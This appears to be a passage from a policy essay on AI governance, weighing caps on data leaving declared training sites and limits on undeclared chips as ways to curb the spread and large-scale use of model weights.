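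An agreement could instead limit how much data leaves a declared training site. If a site could send out only a gigabyte a day, sending a terabyte would take almost three years. But a cap that strict would also stop companies from linking their sites for lawful training, and it would not affect models whose weights are already public, such as Covenant-72B, which its developers released under an open licence.

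Chips still limit what someone can do with a copy of a model. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model on a large scale takes specialised hardware, which is mostly in large data centres and costs more than most groups can afford. A state with a stolen model and 16 chips could not run the thousands of copies it might need to automate its AI research. A limit on undeclared chips therefore remains useful after a model has spread if the danger comes from many copies working at once, but it would offer little protection if one copy could help a small group build a biological weapon.
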